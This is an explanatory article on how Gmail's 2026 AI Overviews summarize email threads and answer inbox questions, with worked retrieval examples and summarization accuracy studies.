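# How Gmail's AI Overviews summarize threads and answer questions about an inbox

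## What did Google add to Gmail in January 2026, and who has it now?

On 8 January 2026, Google added AI Overviews to Gmail, its email service, which about 3 billion people use. An AI Overview is a short text that Gemini, Google's AI model, writes from a user's own email. It can summarize a long email thread, in which case it appears above the messages. It can also answer a question typed into Gmail's search bar, in which case it appears above the search results, with links to the emails it draws on. Google took the name from its web search, where AI Overviews already put a written answer above the list of websites. *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google's launch post, likens the two.

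Google announced both AI Overviews features together. Free accounts worldwide can now get summaries of long email threads, but asking questions about an inbox still requires a paid plan. Personal accounts in Europe, Switzerland, the UK and Japan can't ask questions even with a paid plan.

### What a user sees

Gmail groups an email and its replies into a thread, which can run to dozens of messages. When the user opens a thread, an AI Overview at the top summarizes the main points and the replies. Google calls this thread summary a "conversation summary". Not every thread gets one automatically. If it is missing, the user can click "Summarize this email", according to Google's spring 2026 help page, *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*. The user can also minimize the summary, which stays minimized until they reopen it. If the thread contains a task with a deadline, the summary can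 include a button for setting a reminder, according to a later version of the page, *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*.

The other form begins in the search bar, which at launch showed the prompt "Get answers from Gmail". In Google's example, a homeowner types an ordinary question (an "inbox question" for short) to find out which plumber quoted for a bathroom renovation the year before. According to 9to5Google's launch-day report, *Google announces the future of Gmail with AI Inbox*, the usual search results load while Gmail goes through the inbox and prepares the AI Overview. The answer links to the past threads it draws on, so a user who doubts it can open one of them or continue down the list of results.

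Google has since suggested many other questions on its help page for the feature, *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*, including ones about the check-in code for a rental, the tracking number of a laptop shipment and whether a customer has replied about a sale. A key phrase can also bring up an AI Overview. If none appears, Google advises trying a more descriptive phrase.

Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) gives an example for offices: asking which of a supplier's invoices have been paid and which are still outstanding. This is much harder than finding the check-in code, which is probably in a single email. Gmail has to find every bill from the supplier and every sign of payment, and then Gemini has to match them up. If one email is missing, a paid invoice can be listed as outstanding. Users can ask both kinds of question in the same search bar,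 and the answers may sound equally confident.

### From a list of messages to a written answer

Thread summaries and inbox answers both depend on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Given a passage and an instruction, such as a thread and a request for its main points, the model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. The reply is new text, even where it repeats a name or a price from the emails, so it can read smoothly and still be wrong. For a question about the inbox, Gmail first searches the mailbox for relevant emails, and Gemini works from those.

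Gemini is a family of Google models. Gemini 3 was the latest in January 2026, as Storyboard18 (2026) noted the day after the launch, and Google said it made "many of these improvements" possible. 9to5Google reported that every feature announced that day ran on Gemini 3, but Google's wording leaves open the possibility that some features use other models. Google's later announcements and help pages on AI Overviews in Gmail don't give a version number. Test results for Gemini 3 are therefore at best a rough guide to what a Gmail user gets at the end of the year.

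Before the change, users typed keywords into Gmail's search and got a list of matching emails. They could narrow the results with search operators. For example, "from:" followed by a name keeps only mail from that sender, and "is:unread" keeps only unread messages.

The homeowner has forgotten the plumber's name, so they can't use the "from:" operator, which would find the quote at once. They have to search for keywords such as "plumber", "quote" and "bathroom", then open and read the listed messages until they find the right one.

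In its launch post, Google said it was solving a problem with finding information in an inbox. It wrote that people had needed to become "a power searcher", and that even a successful search left them "staring at a list of messages". Asking the inbox a question is supposed to spare the user both wording a search and reading through the results. A thread summary helps only with the reading, once the user has the right thread open.

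Google published no figures in that post on how often people failed to find an email, or on how often the new answers were right. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reports that Blake Barnes, who heads the product side of Gmail, told reporters that 85% of surveyed users found AI in Gmail most helpful when it used their own content to tailor responses. The survey was Google's own, and it bears more on drafting replies than on finding details in old email. It is some evidence that people want an assistant that can draw on their mail, but little evidence of whether the old search was failing them.

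The old search is still there, but Google states that Gmail does not produce an AI Overview if a query contains a search operator. Someone who wants an answer based only on messages from their accountant therefore can't guarantee that by adding "from:" to the question. They can either name the accountant in the question and hope that Gmail picks the right emails, or search with the operator and read the messages themselves.

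### What was new in January

Paying users already had thread summaries in 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026). Chrome Unboxed reports that users of Google Workspace (Google's set of apps including Gmail, Docs and Drive, which it also sells to businesses and schools) at first had to request each summary by hand. Gmail on phones then began summarizing some longer threads for them automatically.

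The main change in January was the price. Google wrote that thread summaries were rolling out "for everyone at no cost", although the rollout was limited to users in the United States and began in English.

Google added the ability to ask questions about an inbox in Gmail's search bar, but users would have to pay for it, according to the headline of Android Authority's *Gmail now answers your email questions like Google Search* (2026). Some subscribers could already ask Gemini about their mail in a side panel, so the change was that they could now ask where people already search for old emails. Google has since added Gmail Live, which lets users ask questions aloud. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reported that it was reaching Workspace users in the US in October.

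On the same day, Google made the drafting tool Help Me Write and the improved Suggested Replies free. It also gave paying subscribers a Proofread tool and let a group of testers try AI Inbox, a view that picks out tasks and important topics.

### Who can use each form

People with personal accounts can buy one of three subscriptions, Google AI Plus, Pro or Ultra. Plus includes the fewest features. Google's help pages on Gemini in Gmail compare the plans' features but don't give prices. Businesses and schools get the features through their Workspace plans. The table covers each form from the launch onward.

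| Date in 2026 | Form | Plan | Country | Language | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Thread summary | Free personal accounts | US | English | Web, Android and iOS by May |
| 8 January | Inbox question | Google AI Pro and Ultra | US | English | Web, Android and iOS by May |
| 22 April | Inbox question | Adds Workspace Business and Enterprise (Starter, Standard and Plus), Frontline Plus, and Google AI Pro for Education | US | English | Web only for these plans |
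| By May | Thread summary | Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra; eligible Workspace plans | Worldwide | Eight languages | Web, Android and iOS |
| By 13 June | Inbox question | Adds Google AI Plus | US | English | Web and Gmail app |
| 16 June (press report) | Thread summary | Free personal accounts | Worldwide | Eight languages | Web, Android and iOS |
| 16 September (press report) | Inbox question | Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra; the April Workspace plans; AI Expanded Access | Worldwide, except personal accounts in Europe, Switzerland, the UK and Japan | English | In August: web and app for personal plans, web only for work and school |
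| From 10 November | Thread summary | All Workspace plans, for users aged 18 and over | No limit stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The eight languages are English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

Business customers waited longer than consumers for inbox questions. In February, Barnes (2026) announced in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* that some of the January features would go first to companies in the Gemini Alpha group. The general release to business and education plans followed on 22 April, still only in the US and in English, according to the May availability table in Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. People with work and school accounts could ask questions only in a web browser, not in the Gmail app, and the help page for inbox questions still listed this restriction in August.

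Google AI Plus subscribers very probably can ask questions about their inbox, although Google's own pages conflict on this. In May, the availability table listed only Pro and Ultra for inbox questions. By 13 June, Google's help page for the feature included Plus. In August, Google's general comparison of plans, on another help page, still listed only Pro and Ultra for inbox questions, though it listed Plus for thread summaries. The report of the September expansion includes Plus again. That report is the most recent of these sources and matches the help page for the feature, so the August comparison was probably out of date.

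Google expanded free thread summaries beyond the US with less publicity. Android Authority's writer, who lives in India, noticed them on a free account in June and found that Google had changed a support page to include free users globally. The summaries then appeared on only a few of the writer's threads. Google's comparison of plans was also out of date in August, when it still described free summaries as a US offer. Google's November announcement confirms that they are available beyond the US, since it includes personal accounts and names no country.

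Even where AI Overviews are available, they work only if the user has turned on what Google calls smart features, the settings that let Gmail and other apps process a person's content for automated functions. In the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, Google leaves the Workspace part of these settings off by default, according to its spring help page. A free user in Madrid can get thread summaries, but may have to change a setting first.

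The restriction in those places is firmer for inbox questions. TuttoAndroid's *Le panoramiche IA nella ricerca di Gmail sono disponibili per tutti* (2026), an Italian report on Google's September announcement, lists personal accounts in Europe, Switzerland, the UK and Japan as excluded, even those with a paid plan. "Europe" here most likely means the European Economic Area, because the list closely matches the one for smart features. Work accounts are not excluded, so a firm in Milan with an eligible Workspace plan can use inbox questions, but its employees cannot use them on their personal accounts there, even if they pay for Google AI Pro.

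Elsewhere, users must set Gmail to English. A subscriber in Brazil can do this, but the rest of Gmail will then be in English too. Thread summaries don't require the switch because they work in eight languages, including Portuguese.

In November, Google extended thread summaries and a basic version of Help Me Write from certain Workspace plans to all of them, for users aged 18 and over (Google, 2026). It allowed up to 15 days for the features to appear. The features are on by default, but administrators can disable them for an organization and users can turn them off for themselves. Google did not extend inbox questions in the same way. At a university whose plan doesn't include them, staff may now see a summary above every long thread but get only the ordinary list of messages when they type a question into the search bar.

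Free personal accounts also cannot ask inbox questions. Google's list of what they get at no charge includes thread summaries, Help Me Write and Suggested Replies, but not inbox questions. The homeowner with a free account can have Gemini summarize the plumber's emails, but has to find them first. The September expansion was for paid plans, and the November one did not include inbox questions. One sentence on the help page could suggest that the web version is open to all, because it requires a paid plan for AI Overviews "in the Gmail app", but the list of free features does not support that reading.

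## How does Gmail turn a question into an answer?

According to Google's help page, Gmail first finds the emails most relevant to a question, and Gemini then writes the AI Overview from them. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, where retrieval is the search for relevant documents. Without retrieval, a model has almost no information about a person's mail. In *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test from 103,638 emails that a US regulator had made public from the energy company Enron. Systems that answered without retrieval scored below 5%, whereas a model can score above 60% from memory on some popular tests about public facts.

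Google has not published how Gmail carries out each step for personal accounts. It has disclosed more about Workspace Intelligence, the system that finds information for Gemini in business and school accounts. Where Google's disclosures don't settle a point, the best guide is how such systems usually work.

### Why a search comes first

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Gemini 3 Pro has a window of 1 million tokens.

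A mailbox with 50,000 emails of 300 tokens each would contain 15 million tokens, 15 times what fits. That estimate may be low. The median email in Ryan and colleagues' collection has 1,664 characters, or about 416 tokens by the usual rule of four characters per token. At that length, the mailbox would contain about 21 million tokens. But ordinary emails are probably shorter, because Ryan and colleagues had filtered out most emails under 50 words.

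A small mailbox would fit in Gemini's context window. The average mailbox in the Enron collection, for example, has 492 emails, or roughly 280,000 tokens. But Gemini would have to process all of them again for every question, and the user would have to wait. Google's *Workspace Intelligence*, an undated white paper for business customers, rules out fetching all the available data because doing so would overwhelm the context window and cause unacceptable delays. It sets a target of responding within a few seconds.

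Too much text can also make the answers worse. Ryan and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on reworded versions of 1,000 questions drawn from the emails. It scored 79% with all 1,000 original questions and their answers in its context window, and 89% with only the 100 pairs that a search had ranked highest. Extra text probably reduces the accuracy of newer and larger models less, but they still take longer to process it.

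### Interpreting the question

A mailbox of five invented emails is small enough to score by hand. In January 2026, its owner asks which plumber gave them a quote for the bathroom renovation last year, as in Google's launch example.

| Email | Sender | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipework estimate | Reyes Plumbing | 12 May 2025 | My estimate for pipework in your bathroom remodel comes to 4,200 dollars. |
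| Newsletter | Home Ideas Weekly | 3 March 2025 | Bathroom renovation checklist: ask every plumber for a written quote before starting. |
| Tiling quote | Mia Cole | 20 May 2025 | Here is my quote for tiling the bathroom floor and both walls. |
| Boiler quote | Harbor Heating | 9 October 2023 | Our plumber can fit the boiler, and the quote is 2,900 dollars. |
| Insurance quote | Axle Insurance | 1 August 2025 | Your car insurance quote is ready, at 640 dollars for six months. |

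The answer is Reyes Plumbing, but the text of its email uses "estimate" and "remodel" where the question uses "quote" and "renovation", and it doesn't contain the word "plumber".

Before searching, a system of this kind usually works out what the user wants. It takes "who" as a request for a name and turns "last year" into a range of dates, here 1 January to 31 December 2025. If the question had named a person, the system could look for that name among the senders. Words such as "was" and "that" are too common to help, which leaves "plumber", "quote", "bathroom" and "renovation" to search for.

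According to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*, a user can ask Gmail's side panel for emails that a certain person sent last week, and Gemini loads the results as a Gmail search. For business accounts, the white paper describes a "query understanding layer" that works out the intent of a request and plans where to search. The search bar on a personal account probably interprets dates and names in much the same way, but Google has not confirmed this.

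Even when the system interprets a date correctly, it can miss the right email. If the plumber had actually sent the estimate in December 2024, a strict filter for 2025 would remove it. A less strict system would keep emails from outside the range but rank them lower. Google has not disclosed which approach Gmail takes.

### Matching words

Lexical search scores emails by the words they share with the question. The system builds an index in advance that lists which emails contain each word, so it doesn't have to scan the whole mailbox for each question.

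A standard formula for the score is BM25. Google has not said whether Gmail uses it, but researchers routinely use it as a baseline, including in tests on email. For each search word, it multiplies a weight for how rare the word is by a fraction for how prominent the word is in the email. The email's score is the sum over all the search words:

score = Σ IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

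IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the email, N is the number of emails in the mailbox, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF stands for "inverse document frequency", which gives rarer words more weight. The parameters k₁ and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75.

The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In an email of average length, a word that occurs once gives a fraction of 1. If it occurs twice, the fraction is 1.375, and it stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. Long emails contain more words of every kind, so the formula reduces the fraction for them. A single occurrence in an email twice the average length gives 0.71.

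All five invented emails are 12 words long, and none repeats a search word. Every fraction is therefore 1, and the scores are simply sums of the rarity weights:

- "Renovation" occurs in one email and has a weight of 1.39.
- "Plumber" occurs in two and has a weight of 0.88.
- "Bathroom" occurs in three and has a weight of 0.54.
- "Quote" occurs in four and has a weight of 0.29.

The newsletter contains all four words and scores 3.09, the highest in the mailbox. The pipework estimate shares only "bathroom" with the question and scores 0.54, ranking fourth out of five. Lexical search cannot connect "estimate" with "quote" unless someone supplies a list of synonyms.

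### Matching meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The neural network that produces it is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so "estimate for pipework" and "plumber's quote" can have similar embeddings even though they share no words.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists point:

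cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A 1 means the lists point the same way, and a 0 means they have nothing in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. This example uses three invented numbers, which stand for plumbing, prices and home improvement. The question's embedding is (1, 1, 1) and the pipework estimate's is (3, 3, 2). The top line is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The lengths are √3 and √22, which multiply to about 8.12, so the similarity is 8 ÷ 8.12, or about 0.98.

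The newsletter (1, 1, 3) is mostly about home improvement and gets 0.87. The boiler quote (3, 3, 0) gets 0.82, the tiling quote (0, 3, 2) gets 0.80 and the insurance quote (0, 3, 0) gets 0.58. The right email now ranks first.

Google confirms in its white paper that Workspace Intelligence uses embeddings. In its example, which is similar to the plumber's case, a search for "Q3 revenue projections" can find a document titled "Fall Financial Estimates". Google computes the content's embeddings in the background, so when a user asks a question, only the question needs a new embedding.

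Embeddings also have weaknesses. Two invoice numbers that differ by one digit may have almost the same embedding, whereas lexical search easily distinguishes them. Embeddings can also miss text in long emails. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested three search methods on email, and the two neural ones cut off each email after 512 tokens, so they would miss a price at the bottom of a long message. Engineers often avoid this by splitting long texts into passages and embedding each one separately.

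### Combining the results

Because the two methods fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the rankings. BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. A common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each email's position in the two rankings. An email gets 1 / (60 + its position) from each ranking, and the system adds the two numbers.

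A strict date filter removes the 2023 boiler quote, and the other emails move up in the results.

| Email | BM25 score | Cosine similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 3.09 | 0.87 | 0.0325 |
| Pipework estimate | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.0323 |
| Tiling quote | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.0320 |
| Insurance quote | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.0313 |
| Boiler quote | 1.16 | 0.82 | Removed by date |

The newsletter is still narrowly ahead. Many systems therefore add a reranking step, in which a slower, more accurate model scores each shortlisted email against the question. The newsletter's embedding is the same for every question, but a reranker can check whether the newsletter answers this one. The newsletter contains no actual quote, so a good reranker would put it below the pipework estimate, and probably below the tiling quote too.

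In Workspace Intelligence, a "relevance engine" scores and compresses what the search gathered. Google has not disclosed what kind of model does the scoring, or whether the search bar on personal accounts has a similar step.

### How often the right email comes up

Gemini receives only the top k emails in the final ranking. Engineers measure retrieval by Recall@k, the share of questions for which the needed email is among the first k retrieved. (This k is unrelated to k₁ in BM25.) With k set to 2, lexical search alone fails on the plumber question because it retrieves the newsletter and the tiling quote, but the combined ranking has the needed email in its top two.

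One invented question can make embeddings look better than they are. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on the Enron emails, BM25 had a Recall@5 of 87.5%, while ColBERTv2, a neural method that compares texts by meaning, had only 54.1%. They attribute the gap to the questions, which each had to be specific enough to single out one email among ten similar ones. Many therefore contained the names of people or events, which BM25 is good at finding. Someone who has forgotten the plumber's name can't ask that kind of question. The test also differed from Gmail because each search covered all 150 people's mail.

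Ryan and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite each question as a search query. With BM25, Recall@5 fell to 82.5% when the small Llama model rewrote the questions and rose only slightly, to 88.5%, when GPT-4o, a stronger model, did. If a question is rewritten badly, the search can miss an email that it would have found using the user's own words.

Extra words in a question can also make the right email harder to find. Chen and colleagues took 400 of the Enron questions and searched each person's mailbox separately, which is closer to what Gmail does. They then added chatter, hedging and unrelated context to the questions. BM25's Recall@5 fell by 28 percentage points, while that of SPLADE, a neural method that learns how much weight to give each word, fell by only 0.2 points. Among questions whose email BM25 could find before the padding, it still found 95.7% of the emails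 for the least padded quarter but only 44.6% for the most padded quarter.

Google's advice to use a more descriptive phrase is still sound, as long as the phrase describes the email. "The plumber who came about the leaking shower" gives the search more to match, while an apology for having lost the email only adds words that might match by accident. How much these irrelevant words hurt the search depends on which methods Gmail uses, and Google has published no recall figures for Gmail.

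Recall@k as defined here assumes that a single email holds the answer. Google also suggests asking for a project's agreed milestones, which may be spread over several threads. Suppose this question needs six emails, and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If k were 5, the chance would be zero however good the ranking, because the search would return only five emails.

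### Why an inbox is harder to rank than the web

A web search engine can learn from its users' clicks. If thousands of people type the same words and choose the same page, that page is probably a good result. Email search has much less of this evidence, because each mailbox is private and most emails have only one reader, who may never search for them.

Google researchers were publishing on this problem long before Gemini. Xuanhui Wang and colleagues described it in a 2016 paper, *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search*. They had few clicks to learn from, and those clicks were misleading because people tend to click on results near the top. Their method corrected for this tendency.

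A year later, in *Learning from User Interactions in Personal Search via Attribute Parameterization*, Michael Bendersky and colleagues at Google found a way to pool evidence across mailboxes. They grouped clicks by features that many people's emails share, instead of by individual email. This should work well for a delivery notice that a shop sends to thousands of customers in nearly the same form, but less well for a plumber's one-off message, which has less in common with other people's mail.

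Recency also matters more in an inbox. Many of the questions Google suggests are about the next appointment or the latest return, and an old email is the wrong answer to those even if it matches perfectly. In March 2025, Google introduced a "most relevant" order for Gmail search results that took account of how recent an email was, how often the user had clicked on it and whether the sender was a frequent contact. All three factors would count against the Reyes Plumbing email, which is eight months old and comes from someone the homeowner may have written to once.

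This history helps explain why the problem is difficult, but it can't show how Gmail ranks emails for an AI Overview today, because Google may have since replaced any of these methods.

### Writing the answer

Once the search has chosen the emails, Gemini receives them along with the question. In a privacy white paper on Gemini in Workspace, Google calls retrieving a user's own content "corpus grounding" and confirms that the content then goes to the model. Google adds that it leaves out material it has identified as spam, phishing or malware.

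The usual method is to put the emails into the model's instructions one after another, each with a label, a sender and a date, and to tell the model to answer only from them. Chen and colleagues did much the same in their tests, asking for a one-sentence answer that used only the information in the email. Google hasn't published the instructions Gmail gives Gemini or how many emails Gmail includes. The context window is unlikely to limit that number, because 100 emails of 300 tokens each total only 30,000 tokens.

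Workspace Intelligence first cleans up the emails. According to a short guide for business customers, Google removes "messy email chains" and surplus links. This saves space because each reply in a thread often repeats the messages before it, so a price can appear ten times in ten emails. There is a small risk of losing information, because when someone forwards an old conversation, the repeated text may be the only copy in the mailbox.

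In the plumber example, suppose a reranker ranks the pipework estimate first and the tiling quote second, and Gemini receives both. Gemini has to match "estimate" to "quote" and "remodel" to "renovation", and infer from the sender's name that Reyes is a plumber. A good answer would be that Reyes Plumbing quoted 4,200 dollars on 12 May 2025.

If lexical search had worked alone, Gemini would have received the newsletter and the tiling quote instead. It should then respond that these emails don't identify the plumber, but it might name Mia Cole, who sent a bathroom quote in 2025. When the search failed to supply the right email, the models Chen and colleagues tested answered confidently far more often than they reported that the information was missing.

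To cite emails in an answer, many systems have the model add an email's label after each statement that draws on it, and ordinary software turns the labels into links. In other systems, a separate program compares the finished answer with the emails and links to the closest match. Google has not disclosed which method Gmail uses. With the second method, a link may lead to an email that resembles the statement but played no part in producing it.

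### Workspace Intelligence

Google announced Workspace Intelligence on 22 April 2026, the same day it let business customers start asking questions about their inboxes. According to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), Workspace Intelligence supplies Gemini with information from Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, so users don't have to point Gemini to the right material each time.

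If the first search doesn't find enough, the system can run more, for example to look for recent updates from the person leading a project. For the question about a supplier's paid and outstanding invoices, a first search could find the bills, and later ones could look for a payment to match each bill.

The system also uses a map, maintained by Google, of how people, projects and files in an organization are connected. It can use a short-term record of recent activity to choose between similar results. If an employee asks for the latest project matrix just after reading one and discussing it in a chat, that file moves up the ranking. Smaller models direct the searches to save time, and a single ranking covers emails, documents and chats.

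Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* warns administrators that if they turn off Gmail as a source for Workspace Intelligence, their users may lose AI Overviews in Gmail search. This warning is the best evidence that inbox questions rely on the system, but it covers only work and school accounts, and the word "may" leaves some doubt even for those.

Google has published nothing comparable for personal accounts. Subscribers could ask questions about their inboxes more than three months before Google announced Workspace Intelligence, so the first version either worked without it or used parts of it that Google had not yet named publicly. It would make sense for Google to run one search system for both kinds of account, and the two probably share at least the embeddings, but this is a guess.

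An AI Overview in Gmail doesn't necessarily use everything that Workspace Intelligence can reach. Google says the answers are based on the user's emails and doesn't mention files, chats or the web. If an employee's only copy of a quote is in Drive, the Gmail search bar may not find it.

### Attachments and the current model

Many tradespeople send a quote as a PDF with a message such as "Please see attached". Google's help page for AI Overviews in Gmail doesn't mention attachments, so it is unclear whether an Overview can use the price in the PDF. Google does list finding attachments as a use of the similar AI Overviews in Google Chat, its messaging app, but that only covers locating the file, which is easier than answering from its contents.

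Google hasn't made clear whether AI Overviews use the contents of attachments. One of the suggested questions for Gmail is about finding concert tickets, which often arrive as attachments, but the email itself usually gives the event and the date. Workspace Intelligence can search PDFs and images as part of its Drive source, but a file attached to an email isn't in Drive unless someone saves it there. If an answer doesn't include a price, the user may need to open the email and check the attachment.

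Google has not disclosed which Gemini model writes the answers now. At the January launch, the name Gemini 3 covered several models, including the large Pro and the cheaper Flash. Google has since released newer models, and by September TuttoAndroid was covering Gemini 3.8 Live, a model for conversation. Google can change the model behind the search bar without announcing it. It may use more than one, with a small model to interpret the question and a larger one to write the answer.

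## How does Gmail summarize a long thread?

When a user opens a thread, Gmail already has the emails to summarize, so it doesn't have to search for them. The whole thread will usually fit in Gemini's context window. Forty emails of the median length in the Enron collection come to about 17,000 tokens. Even if every reply quoted all the earlier messages in full, the total would be about 340,000 tokens, a third of Gemini 3 Pro's limit.

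The hard part of summarizing a thread is deciding what to leave out. Someone who opens a thread hasn't said what they want to know, as they would by asking which plumber sent a quote. Gemini has to guess which few points matter to that reader, then shorten them without changing their meaning.

### When a summary appears

Google's launch post gave the example of an email with dozens of replies, but shorter threads can get a summary too. Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025), which announced an earlier version for phones, said summaries would appear where helpful, "such as longer email threads or messages with several replies". The help pages for the current version give no minimum number of messages, so users can't predict which threads Gmail will summarize.

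Google also said in its 2025 announcement that the summary would include later replies. The current help pages don't explain how updates work, but Gmail very probably still updates its summaries, since a summary without the latest replies would be little use for catching up. Google hasn't disclosed whether Gemini rereads the whole thread each time or adds to the existing summary. Adding to it would be riskier, because the summary could still include a decision that someone has since reversed.

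A user can report a mistake in a summary by clicking "Bad suggestion" below it. In 2025, Google planned for Gmail to minimize new summaries by default for people who often collapse them.

A user who sets a reminder from a summary can change its date and later mark the task complete. The reminder appears at the top of the inbox on the due date and stays there for four days unless the user dismisses it. Google first described these reminders as available only on phones and tablets, but the later help page gives instructions for computers. Reminders make it more important that Gemini gets dates right, because a user who accepts an outdated deadline will be reminded on the wrong day.

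### An eight-message example

Suppose that the homeowner, Ana, had replied to the Reyes Plumbing estimate and copied in Ben, Ana's partner. The thread might have continued like this:

| Date in 2025 | Sender | New text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Reyes | My estimate for pipework in your bathroom remodel comes to 4,200 dollars. |
| 13 May | Ana | Could you do it for 3,900 if we buy the taps ourselves? |
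| 14 May, morning | Reyes | Yes, as long as the old pipes under the floor are sound. I can start on 9 June. |
| 14 May, evening | Ana | Agreed, please go ahead. |
| 20 May | Ben | Can we move the shower to the other wall? |
| 22 May | Reyes | Yes, for another 650, so 4,550 in total. The payment schedule is attached. |
| 23 May | Ana | We accept the new total. Can you still start on the 9th? |
| 24 May | Reyes | Sorry, it will have to be 16 June. Please pay the deposit by 2 June. |

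A faithful summary could read: "Reyes Plumbing will do the pipework for 4,550 dollars, including 650 for moving the shower. You are buying the taps, and the price is based on the old pipes being sound. Work starts on 16 June. The deposit is due by 2 June, and the payment schedule is attached."

This summary reads just as well: "Reyes Plumbing agreed to do the pipework for 3,900 dollars, including taps, and will start on 9 June. Ana later asked about moving the shower, and Reyes confirmed that this is possible. The deposit is due by 2 June."

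Only the sentence about the deposit is entirely right. The price and the start date are out of date, the taps are not included, and it was Ben who asked about the shower. The summary also omits the condition about the old pipes. If Ana relied on it, the household would budget $650 too little and have no taps when the plumber arrived.

The errors in the wrong summary are easy to miss because almost everything in it comes from the thread. Ana did offer 3,900 dollars, and Reyes did accept. Someone who checked the price against only those two emails would think it was right, because the parties didn't replace it until 22 and 23 May.

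Researchers often check summaries one sentence at a time. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) uses three AI agents for this. One defends the summary, another challenges it, and an adjudicator decides. The adjudicator's instructions include examples of a wrong name, a reversed cause and effect, and an event that never happened. Naming Ana instead of Ben is a wrong-name error. The adjudicator would need to compare the sentence with the whole thread to catch the old price.

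### Why threads are difficult

If every reply in the example repeated the earlier messages, Ana's offer of 3,900 dollars would appear in all seven emails, while the final total of 4,550 dollars would appear in only three. A model that gave repeated text more weight would favor the wrong price. Google removes repeated text in Workspace Intelligence, but it hasn't said whether it also does this before summarizing a Gmail thread.

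Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) warn in *ThreadSumm*, a study of online discussion threads, that summarizers can also give too much weight to whatever comes first. In an email thread, that is often an opening offer or a plan that people later drop.

When several people are writing, the model also has to track who asked for something and who agreed to it. Ben's question about the shower didn't commit anyone to paying for the move. Reyes quoted a price, and Ana accepted it. If Ana had never replied, a faithful summary would have to call the $4,550 a proposal, even though it was the latest figure in the thread.

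A summary can easily omit a condition because people may state it only once. Nobody mentions the old pipes again after 14 May, but the price still depends on them. A summary that kept only the most discussed topics would mention the shower but leave out the pipes.

Some facts aren't in the text of the emails. The size of Ana's deposit is in the attached payment schedule, and Google's help pages on thread summaries don't mention attachments. Even a system that reads attachments may not have every file it needs. *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting tasks, drew some of its tasks from Enron threads with spreadsheets attached. *Finch* found relatively few threads that had both a clear goal and all the files needed to carry it out. Other threads had only some of the files attached.

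### How much a summary leaves out

Researchers have published little on how current models summarize email threads, so most of the recent evidence comes from other kinds of conversation. Email was an established research subject before these models existed. The 2021 EmailSum project, for example, included a model that processed each thread both as a series of emails and as a series of words.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest large test, reported in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They asked 28 models to summarize 1,800 conversations, including meetings, customer service exchanges and medical consultations, but no email threads. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a list of key facts for each conversation, and four of the researchers reviewed the facts it later flagged as doubtful. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then checked how many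 of the key facts each summary included and whether the conversation supported the summary's statements.

| Model | Conversations | Key facts included | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All six types | 70.4% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Customer service | 81.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meetings | 61.6% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All six types | 58.7% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Customer service | 68.5% | 94.4% |
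| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Meetings | 46.2% | 97.1% |

Both models left out key facts far more often than they made unsupported statements. The customer service exchanges averaged 266 tokens and two speakers, about the size of Ana's thread. The meetings averaged about 10,000 tokens and eight speakers, more like a long office thread. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than a third of the key facts in the meetings, and the cheaper Flash missed more than half.

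Newer Gemini models may well include more, and GPT-5 reached 81.7% in the same test. But the researchers set no length limit. If Gmail keeps its summaries to a few lines, they will have to leave out more than the test summaries did, whichever model writes them.

Even if 96% of statements are supported, many summaries can contain an error. If a summary makes eight statements and each independently has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 0.96⁸, or about 72%, so more than one summary in four would contain an error. This is a rough estimate, because errors probably cluster in difficult threads and the checking was imperfect. Zhou and colleagues compared DeepSeek's verdicts on support with those of human annotators and found that its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported statements) was 87%.

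Letting a model reason before it answers seems to reduce omissions but not errors. The reasoning version of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B included 68.9% of the key facts, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version. But a slightly smaller share of its statements were supported, 93.9% compared with 95.3%.

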